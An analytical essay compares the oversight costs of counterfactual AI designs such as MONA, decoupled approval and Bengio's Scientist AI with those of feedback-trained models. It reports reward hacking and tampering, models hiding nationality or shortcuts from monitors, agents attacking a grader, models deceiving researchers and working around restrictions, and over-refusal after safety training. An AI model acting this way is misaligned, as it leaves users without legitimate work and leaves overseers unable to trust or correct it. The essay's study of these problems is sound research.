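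Small risks from many answers can also add up. If a developer allows the total log-odds of harm to rise by 1 over a million answers and divides that increase equally among them, each answer can add only 0.000001, far less than any realistic Predictor could measure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the limit for single answers doesn't guarantee safety over a whole deployment, and they leave the division of the risk to future work. Their framework also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which wouldn't be true for a sepsis alert.

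The Predictor doesn't act, so outside code must do the planning. *AI Safety* gives the example of a scaffold that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and fixed thresholds determine whether the patch goes ahead. For a task of 50 steps with 20 possible actions at each, estimating all three probabilities for every action would take 3,000 predictions, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning picks each action directly.

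The scaffold also needs a source of good proposals. A feedback-trained agent could supply them, but then the whole system would no longer avoid feedback training. The Predictor may use tools such as search, as long as developers judge any learned choice of tool by whether it improves the predictions. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent outside the paper's scope, so the part of the proposal that would compete most directly with today's products is the least developed.

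### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Researchers have tested less complete versions of the idea, in which an agent still acts and learns from feedback but can gain less by influencing that feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions from its current policy, carries out the first, and asks a supervisor about the second. Training then makes that second action more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's approval.

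Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but sets the next score to 10. At first it does each half the time. If it gets feedback on the action it carries out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, the false 10 goes to whichever action the agent asked about. Working scores 1 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 5.5, while tampering scores 0 or 10, an average of 5. The agent therefore learns to work. But the difference between the averages has shrunk to half a point, while each action's scores vary by 9 or 10 points. The agent would need about 720 scores for each action before the difference was twice its standard error, although the noise would fall as the agent tampered less.

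*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) compares agents trained with decoupled approval to several alternatives. One group also learned from approval without looking ahead, but their approval was for the action they actually took, so the comparison separates the effect of decoupling from that of short-sightedness. Another group used ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering.

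The approvals came from the value estimates of a reference agent, whose performance was the target for the others, so the approval-trained agents had a supervisor that was very good at the task. In real work, people would have to judge an action without seeing its result, and an agent's performance could fall much further if they judged badly.

Decoupled approval is only partly counterfactual. The supervisor judges an action that the agent didn't take, but judges it in the actual world, where the agent's real action may already have corrupted the score. Developers could also choose between finished agents by their results, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

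### An overseer's foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a similar principle for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for every later reward. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives it credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer's approval of an action depends on the action's expected usefulness for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a fixed formula, but its approval must not depend on the action's observed result. An agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of each step.

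In the programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that its code passed. If its code would pass six of ten thorough tests but all ten trivial ones, ordinary training gives 1.6 points for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 1 point in either case.

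Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The MONA model got a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, so it had a negative alignment tax on the measure a user would care about. The comparison is fair in that Farquhar and colleagues gave both models the same feedback. It is somewhat artificial because they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

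In a second experiment, performance fell in a way that an owner would want. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever flagged these summaries. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, so it missed only the possible gain of up to 30 percentage points from discriminating.

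The experiment is weaker evidence about how monitoring leads models to hide things. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" used a small gridworld to study longer tasks. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2. Each step subtracts 0.01, so if the honest route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the honest route earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.70. Ordinary agents learned the trick, but the MONA agent pushed in one box.

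The MONA agent's approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, and an agent that looks far enough ahead learns to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a setting at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. But a developer would have to find that setting without knowing in advance what trick the agent might learn.

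The loan task also shows why the overseer must not use observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with a score for the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. Automatic scoring of outcomes is cheap and widely used, so giving it up is expensive. If an agent takes 200 steps on each of 10,000 tasks, scoring outcomes requires 10,000 scores, while MONA requires a judgement for each step, or 2 million in total. Those judgements would cost 20,000 dollars from an AI overseer at a cent each, or 4 million dollars from people paid 2 dollars each.

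An agent trained with MONA also passes up good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Suppose a move like that wins 60 percent of the time but experts estimate 40, while a conventional move wins 55 percent of the time and they estimate that correctly. An agent trained on the experts' approval plays the conventional move, which lowers its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so this loss doesn't make the agent any safer. In running a company, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand could be either brilliant or fraudulent, and rejecting it may be worth the loss.

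Like decoupled approval, MONA is less strict than consequence-invariant training. It lets an agent earn the immediate reward from its environment, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It also does nothing to prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering a user or writing code that lists the expected test answers.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because the risks were still limited, and recommended better monitoring instead. That advice now looks dated. *AI Safety* describes how, in July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, mainly to find out how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. MONA is meant to discourage this kind of multi-step trick. But the language models in the MONA experiments took only two steps per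 task, so the results give little idea of how much performance an agent trained with MONA would lose on a task with hundreds of steps.

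## What feedback-trained systems pay for their own oversight

Safety measures for feedback-trained systems also take resources and limit what the systems do. Safety training takes computing time and can make a model worse at other work. The released model refuses some harmless requests, and people have to check its work for flattery and cheating. As with counterfactual designs, some of these burdens arise in training, some recur with every use, and some come from tasks the system no longer does.

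### Ability lost in safety training

Some of the largest recent losses in accuracy from safety training are in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model, each to imitate the responses in a different published safety dataset. The average safety score rose from 38.3 percent to at least 98.4 percent, but average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8 percent to between 18.5 and 40.7 percent. On one set of competition-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent in the worst case.

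Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the style of the examples, which other models had written, so they had the model rewrite every example in its own words before training on it. A program kept the original wording if the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the instructions. Rewriting the examples recovered 77 percent of the lost accuracy with one dataset, 58 percent with another and 20 percent with the third.

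In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues change the training steps instead of the examples. They remove the part of each step that would affect ordinary work, which they estimate from a small sample of ordinary tasks. Suppose a step moves the model 4 units in a direction that leaves ordinary work alone and 3 units in a direction that harms it, and both movements improve safety. The method removes the 3 units. The immediate gain in safety is proportional to the squared length of the step, which falls from 25 to 16, so the shortened step keeps 64 percent of the gain.

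*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction in reinforcement learning, but drops the 3 units only if they would do harm and keeps them if they would improve ordinary work. It also rewards the model separately for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe advice.

The table compares these methods with more ordinary safety training. For SAVeR², the ordinary method is reinforcement learning with a single safety score.

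| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, four reasoning tests, DirectRefusal dataset | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| s1.1-7B, same tests, R1-ACT dataset | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| s1.1-7B, same tests, STAR-1 dataset | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
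| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, five general tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

The newer methods can also lose some safety. On Llama, the correction that raised instruction-following from 43.3 to 57.7 lowered one safety score from 99.9 to 94.5 and another from 59.4 to 45.8.

The size of the tax depends heavily on the experiment. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's average by 17 points, but Sun, Liu and colleagues report a loss of only 4 points for a DeepSeek model of the same size trained on that dataset. The two teams used different tests, and Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before finishing its answer gets no credit, which may explain why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7 on one test where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, scored 57.4.

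Averages can also hide losses. The DeepSeek model lost less than a point overall with SAVeR², but its score on recent programming problems fell from 39.8 to 33.7, while its scores on two older tests, where it was already near 90 percent, rose slightly. Such losses are hard to detect on benchmarks where leading models already score about the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found this problem in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A measured loss of one or two points may therefore be noise.

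Most of this training is quick. Sun and colleagues needed 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training on 10,000 examples and 2 hours 56 minutes with their correction. Training that mixed in ordinary tasks took 4 hours 5 minutes and used six times as much text. InstructGPT's developers used a similar remedy in 2022, when they mixed pretraining text into their reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues got their model to refuse harmful requests with as few as ten examples.

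At that scale, training costs far less than the Scientist AI Predictor's new round of pretraining or an oracle's 50,000 hidden forecasts. Larger models need much more equipment. Sun, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 processors to train a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. The model lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. A commercial laboratory must also pay raters and safety testers, and none of these experiments includes their wages.

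### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful if it starts refusing requests it could safely answer. For instance, it might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the question looks somewhat like a request for help with violence.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used three test sets to measure how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 4.7 percent of them. After SAVeR² training, the version that kept its general score at 64.8 refused 47.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced refusals to 22.3 percent but lowered the average on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1.

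These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, since the requests were chosen to confuse the model. If 1 percent of a service's 10,000 daily questions resembled those requests, safety training that raises the refusal rate on them from 4.7 to 22.3 percent would cause about 18 extra refusals a day. A counterfactual oracle with an erasure probability of 1 percent would withhold 100 answers a day. The two losses would be equal if 5.7 percent of questions resembled those requests. A refused customer is also better off than one whose answer was erased, because the refused customer can rephrase the question or ask another service.

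In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models questions from two large surveys of public opinion in the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with those of people there. Models tuned to follow instructions refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions, such as ones about domestic violence or religious tolerance, and 12.4 percent of benign ones, such as how important family is. The researchers attribute only the difference of 11.5 percentage points to safety training, since a model may decline a benign question for other reasons, such as having no family.

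The refusals increased with each stage of training. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model refused 9.3 percent of sensitive questions after learning from example responses, 18.6 percent after preference training and 35.7 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was no worse at the end than at the start.

Much of the relevant information also seems to remain in the models when they refuse to answer. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. On the sensitive questions, these matched the survey results slightly better than the answers models gave when they didn't refuse (0.718 versus 0.690, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking how an average person in the country would respond recovered some of the suppressed answers.

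Over-refusal is therefore easier to repair than an oracle's inability to answer questions that nobody can score. It may even be avoidable, since GPT-5 had almost no extra refusals on sensitive questions and the highest accuracy on them. The study included only 29 such questions, so its exact percentages are uncertain, but the large differences between models suggest that how a model is trained matters a good deal. Among models of known size, the rate of extra refusals did not reliably rise or fall with size.

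### Flattery and cheating

Safety training has a drawback because it changes the model. Even before anyone adds safety measures, feedback training has another problem, because a model can raise its score by influencing the scorer.

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it visibly lost a few days of work and had to return the product to an earlier version. Flattery that affects only a few users would be harder to notice. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful encouragement to the 2 percent of simulated users who approved of it. Suppose those users approve of every harmful response and no honest one, while 80 percent of the other users approve either way. Average approval then rises from 78.4 to 80.4 percent as the model learns to harm the 2 percent. A developer could easily mistake that for an ordinary improvement, since Cursor's live training raised the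 share of edits that users kept by a similar proportion.

To find the harm, the developer would have to examine responses to particular kinds of user, and keep paying for this as long as the model learns from approval. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, conclude that reward and safety scores can improve while a model's alignment remains uncertain. They also find that the amount of flattery varies with the task, the preference data and the training method, so no single figure for the cost of flattery would apply to every model.

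Work scored by a program has a similar problem, which is cheating on the tests. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 changes and 80 pass their tests, but 8 of those pass only because the agent exploited a weakness in the tests. The true success rate is 72 percent, and somebody has to review all 80 passing changes to find the 8. At 15 minutes each, the review takes 20 hours, or two and a half hours for every cheat found.

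Learning to cheat on small things can make a model more likely to cheat when more is at stake. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on examples of exploiting a scoring method in ways that did only minor harm, then gave them tasks where exploiting it would do serious harm. The rate of successful cheating on those tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent. In another test, they trained only on tasks without oversight, and cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent.

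All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have partly learned a pattern that would be less useful in real work. But several standard models cheated often without this training. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each succeeded on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives a more reassuring result. The researchers trained GPT-OSS and Kimi models with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how models pick up such habits in practice, and the models reliably learned to cheat. The models also cheated in some new settings, including a chess test, but missed some shortcuts that the researchers thought obvious. The researchers found almost no other misbehaviour in the models' self-reports or in tests of their behaviour.

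The two experiments are compatible if cheating spreads to new tasks without bringing a general tendency to do harm. For a developer, cheating would then mostly make the system's work unreliable. That is still expensive for a company that wants an agent to run for hours without supervision, because the company must either pay to have the work checked or keep having people do the task.

### Three cases at the laboratories

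Developers can reduce the cost of checking by having software read a model's written reasoning, which often shows when the model is taking a shortcut. This works only if training leaves the reasoning informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning itself.

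Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 percent rise applies to all shortcuts, it took 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Software that read the reasoning would have recorded about 10 percent fewer shortcuts, while the total rose by 26 percent. This calculation is rough because suspicious features in a solution don't prove that the model cheated.

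The run was small and was not part of a released model. Mentions did not fall in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first run. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so it gives up a possible way to correct the model in order to keep a way to monitor it.

Even that policy may not keep the reasoning reliable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its reasoning better than any current model can, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

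Safety problems can keep a developer from releasing a more capable model on schedule. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected a major improvement, especially on work without human help. In September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

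GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a better model. That delay is shorter than the 100 days that lose the race in Kokotajlo's example, but it matters to a company that had released several models in September alone. OpenAI may have reused much of the work on GPT-6.1, in which case the delay was most of the loss. If it had to start again, it also lost the money it spent on a training run.

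Anthropic lost a realistic way to test its models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its testers can still use imitation websites, but somebody has to build them, and a model may behave differently on them.

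### What a counterfactual design would avoid

A counterfactual oracle would not be rewarded for flattery, because an automatic scorer decides its reward and nobody reads the answers it scores. The Scientist AI Predictor would not be either, because its developers are not allowed to train it on approval. But both designs also give up the useful things a model can learn from approval.

Agents built to be indifferent to interruption or to limit their impact would still have a reason to flatter users if users' ratings were part of their reward. Those designs change what an agent gains from being stopped or from altering its surroundings, but a compliment that raises its rating would still increase its reward.

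Hiding answers does not fix weak tests. If a test suite misses a serious bug, an oracle earns full reward for a faulty program whether or not anyone reads the program, just as a feedback-trained model does. MONA would discourage only cheating that takes several steps. The Predictor gets no such score for its actions, so it has none to exploit, but it relies on software to label its evidence correctly.

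A counterfactual oracle would also still have to refuse some questions. Erasure removes its incentive to manipulate readers, but a reader can still misuse an accurate answer about a toxin. The developer would need a way to withhold such answers, and any such method would sometimes withhold harmless ones. An oracle built from an existing language model might also need the same safety training as feedback-trained systems, in addition to the erasures.

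The oracle can only answer questions, so it could not have repeated Claude's actions on government websites, but it also could not do the useful work that companies give agents internet access for. Low-impact agents would keep that access and have some reason to avoid lasting damage. Their developers would still need realistic tests and might have to shelve a model that failed.

No published study seems to have compared a counterfactual oracle with a feedback-trained language model on the same task and counted the resources each uses for oversight. The closest experiments compare one part of a design with ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues did this for MONA, but their comparison model had no monitoring or safety training, so it represents training without safeguards rather than a model a laboratory would release. The decoupled approval experiments did include a comparison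 system with a tampering detector, but only in simulated worlds.

These losses also come in different units. An alignment tax is measured in test points, erasure in missing answers, and a shelved model in time lost. A study could convert them all into money for one service, but the result would depend on what that service's customers valued.

Choosing the task is harder still. A fair trial could have two copies of a language model make the same profit forecasts, score one copy only on hidden forecasts and the other on published ones, and let investors act on the published forecasts. The hidden copy would learn as slowly as the forecasting service's oracle, which needed 500 days to become reliable. The trial would also be a poor test of flattery, because both copies would learn from company accounts rather than users' approval. A trial on personal advice would test flattery better, but no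 program could score the oracle's hidden answers.

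## The argument that counterfactual designs cannot compete

Sceptics doubt that leading AI companies will use counterfactual designs, however safe the designs turn out to be. Their case has four premises:

1. Developers adopt whatever performs best for its cost.
2. Counterfactual designs do worse at the things users pay for.
3. Engineering and scale won't close the gap.
4. The added safety mostly benefits other people, so nobody repays the developer for it.

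If all four premises are true, few developers will use these designs. The premises come from different people, some of whom want such designs to succeed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, reports nearly the whole argument. He says critics of Scientist AI argue that it might arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems improve so fast and cost so much to match.

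### What developers adopt

Bengio's account of the companies is the best support for the claim that performance comes first. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the leaders he has spoken with at the major laboratories share his concerns. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. Bengio told Wiblin that these companies have the means to try a different approach, but that competition is so fierce that they put all their attention into small changes to the current one.

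Wiblin added that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method would fall behind its main rival if the method failed. A company that is losing has less to lose. Suppose a new method has a 20 percent chance of working. A leader worth 100 would be worth 110 if it worked and 60 if it didn't, an average of 70, so it would keep the old method. A struggling company worth 10 might end up worth 100 or 5, an average of 24, so it should try the new method. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might do it.

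Developers also care how easily a method fits into their existing training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and reduces general ability only a little. Their method only adds text to the training data. They had language models write millions of documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data. On questions about such situations, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. After further training, the models scored 2 to 4 percentage points below an ordinary model across seven tests of general ability. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try the method on a nearly finished model.

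Tice and colleagues have no data on which methods companies have adopted, but Bengio's account supports them. By their standard, some counterfactual designs have much better prospects than others. Neutrality about shutdown works with the policy-gradient training that laboratories already use. MONA changes only which rewards an action gets credit for, but it needs a judgement of every step. Safe interruptibility requires a different learning algorithm. A counterfactual oracle changes the product as well as the training, because some customers get no answer. The Scientist AI Predictor can use ordinary networks and the usual raw text, but it must be trained from scratch on relabelled data with a new objective.

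Buyers don't always choose the most capable system. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, many people pay for the most intelligent model, but the cost of a task falls enormously once a freely licensed model can do it. A company could therefore sell a safe system that isn't the most capable, but it would have to charge about as little as suppliers of freely licensed models do.

Insurers could charge less for safer AI systems, but the discount may be too small to make up for lost revenue. If a company's AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a 50-million-dollar claim, the expected claim is 50,000 dollars a year. A design that halved the chance would save 25,000 dollars a year. If the company had 10 million dollars of AI revenue, losing 1 percent of it would cost 100,000 dollars. Insurers also need a record of claims to set a discount, and an unused design has none.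 The discount also wouldn't reflect harm above the policy's limit, which would be most of the harm in a catastrophe.

Governments can impose the same requirements on every company at once. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for internal controls meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding.

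None of these commitments favours a counterfactual design. An auditor who checks whether a model enters systems it shouldn't will be as satisfied with strict access permissions on a feedback-trained agent as with an impact penalty, and permissions are probably cheaper. A rule would favour counterfactual designs only if it addressed what a system gains by influencing people. For example, a regulator could forbid developers to score a forecasting system on outcomes that its published forecasts may have affected, which would allow a counterfactual oracle but not a service that learned from its published forecasts.

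### Replacements and components

Counterfactual designs look weakest as complete replacements for today's systems. Bengio concedes that people want agents and that a predictor alone isn't one. A counterfactual oracle can't hold a conversation, and by the earlier estimate it could take over only 2 to 11 percent of chatbot use.

A narrow system can still compete if its buyers want only what it can do. Hubinger makes this point about two other designs that exclude whole kinds of work. STEM AI would work only on science, engineering and mathematics, and would not model people. Hubinger still thinks its economic benefits could surpass those of any other advanced AI. With microscope AI, people train a predictive model, study what it has learned and then make the decisions themselves. That would be too expensive for small everyday decisions, but it could suit an organisation that makes a few large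 ones. Central banks or investment funds might buy a counterfactual oracle for similar reasons.

Bengio also disputes that the Predictor would do worse. Bengio believes a system built on it could reason better than current models, because models that learn the causes of things should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical, because if that were true, companies would be investing more in the approach. Bengio replied that the mathematics wasn't public yet. It has been public since mid-2026, but Bengio and colleagues say that competitive predictions depend on assumptions separate from the safety argument, and these still need testing.

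A developer can avoid much of the loss by keeping a feedback-trained agent and adding a counterfactual part. LawZero recommends using the Predictor this way to monitor frontier systems. *AI Safety* describes an arrangement in which the agent proposes an action and the Predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms. The surrounding software can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. The agent still does the writing and planning, so users keep most of what they pay for.

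The remaining loss depends on how many steps the Predictor checks. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per task, and 10 of them, such as payments and deletions, could do serious harm. Suppose also that the Predictor wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless actions it checks. Checking every step would then interrupt 87 percent of tasks at least once, while checking only the 10 risky steps would interrupt just under 10 percent. If a new plan resolves nine in ten of the interruptions in that second case, a person has to deal with about 1 task in 100.

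Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 risky actions is harmful, and the Predictor stops 90 percent of the harmful ones. Over 10,000 tasks, it stops 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. About eleven false alarms for each harm prevented is worthwhile if the harm is a deleted database and a false alarm takes a minute of computing time.

A capable agent can look for the Predictor's mistakes. In his podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. An agent much smarter than the Predictor could find harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Asking the agent for new plans gives it more chances to do this. If the Predictor misses 10 percent of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries five harmful plans gets at least one past it 41 percent of the time. If the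 agent also loses reward whenever the Predictor stops it, training can teach it which plans get through.

Bengio proposes two remedies. The Predictor can estimate how reliable each answer is and reject a question when the estimate is too low. Developers can also train one model as both agent and guardrail, so that the agent doesn't become much smarter than the guardrail, but this means replacing the feedback-trained agent. A Predictor added to somebody else's agent is therefore the easiest version to adopt, but also the easiest to get around.

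Fraud teams already use one component of a counterfactual design when they let through a random sample of suspicious payments to train a more accurate model. A forecasting company might hide a few of its forecasts for the same commercial reason. To have a counterfactual oracle, it would then only have to stop training on the forecasts that people had read.

### What scale can and can't fix

Growth reduces some of the losses from counterfactual designs and makes others worse.

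| Loss | Effect of growth |
|---|---|
| Share of answers an oracle hides | Falls to a tenth when questions increase a thousandfold |
| Training cost of a Predictor, per answer | Falls as it answers more questions |
| Wait for an outcome to score | Unchanged |
| Requests that no program can score | Unchanged |
| Error caused by people reading a forecast | Can rise with the number of readers |
| Useful work an impact penalty prevents | Can rise as the agent foresees more of its effects |

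Newcomers would find it hardest to pay for training a Predictor. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about 35 million dollars and hopes to raise hundreds of millions, but a model at the true frontier would cost billions. If training cost 2 billion dollars, it would add 20 cents to the cost of each answer when spread over 10 billion answers, but only 0.2 cents when spread over a trillion. An established company could absorb the cost much more easily than LawZero, but it also has more to lose if the method fails.

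Testing whether the Predictor trails ordinary models at small scale would cost far less. LawZero plans to train small Predictors from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which comes to about $40,000 at $2 an hour. LawZero could afford the comparison even if a Predictor needed ten times as much computing, though results from small models wouldn't establish whether any gap would widen or close at the frontier.

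Engineering can sometimes make a fixed loss shrink. In Wei Dai's contest entries, for example, an oracle predicts what experts would write. As such a service grows and erases a smaller share of its answers, the experts do less work per answer.

### Lost performance as months of delay

A loss of performance matters commercially because it puts a company behind its rivals, so it helps to express the loss as time. To do this, subtract the points that a safety design loses from the leading model's score, then find when a public model first reached the result:

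delay = today − first date on which the best public score was at least s − d

Here s is the score without the safety design and d is the number of points lost.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones by looking up when a closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that puts older and newer models on the same scale. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

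If the leading laboratory adopted a design that lost 31 points, its product would be three months behind and no better than a model anyone can download. If the design lost 45 points, the product would be six months behind and score below Kimi. The top score rose by about 10 points a month over the last 93 days and by fewer than 8 a month over the last 177, so losing 10 points means falling roughly 30 to 39 days behind. This is approximate because the top score jumps when companies release new models.

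How long a leader can be delayed without losing its lead depends on the test used to measure that lead. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, so one point equals about two weeks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The alignment taxes that researchers have measured, including the 2 to 4 points in Tice and colleagues' experiment, come from other tests. Converting them into months would require testing the models with and without the safety measure on one of these indexes.

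Extra computing can also be converted into a delay. If the computing power a company can afford doubles every six months, a design that needs 40 percent more of it delays the company by 6 × log₂(1.4), or about 2.9 months, and one that needs twice as much delays it by six months.

A three-month delay doesn't have to grow, since the safer system can improve as fast as its rivals. But it will grow if the company uses its own safer models for research and they slow that research down because they are weaker. If research goes 10 percent slower, the company loses about five more weeks each year. It could avoid this by using a feedback-trained model for its own research and selling only the safer one. But Bengio considers it an extremely dangerous bet to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation.

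A score gap can't be converted into a delay for tasks that a design can't do at all. A counterfactual oracle can't hold a conversation, though much older chatbots could, and waiting won't change that. An average score can hide this. Suppose a design matches the leader's score of 368 on 90 percent of tasks and scores zero on the rest. If the index is a simple average, the design scores 331, which looks like a delay of about four months. But four months later, it still scores zero on those tasks. A developer should therefore report the delay on tasks the design can do separately from the share of demand it can't serve. In this example, the delay is zero and the share is 10 percent.

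### Who benefits from the added safety

Suppose each of ten competing laboratories could adopt a safety design for 10 million dollars a year. Each adoption would prevent 100 million dollars of expected harm, of which 5 million would have fallen on each laboratory and 50 million on everyone else. A laboratory that adopts the design alone pays 10 million and saves 5 million, so it would be better off not adopting it. But if all ten adopt it, each pays 10 million and saves 50 million.

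Bengio describes competition between AI companies, and between countries, as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Each does what is rational for itself, such as cutting corners on safety, and everyone ends up worse off. He therefore wants international agreements as well as better designs. In the example, a binding rule would leave each laboratory 40 million dollars a year better off than if none adopted the design.

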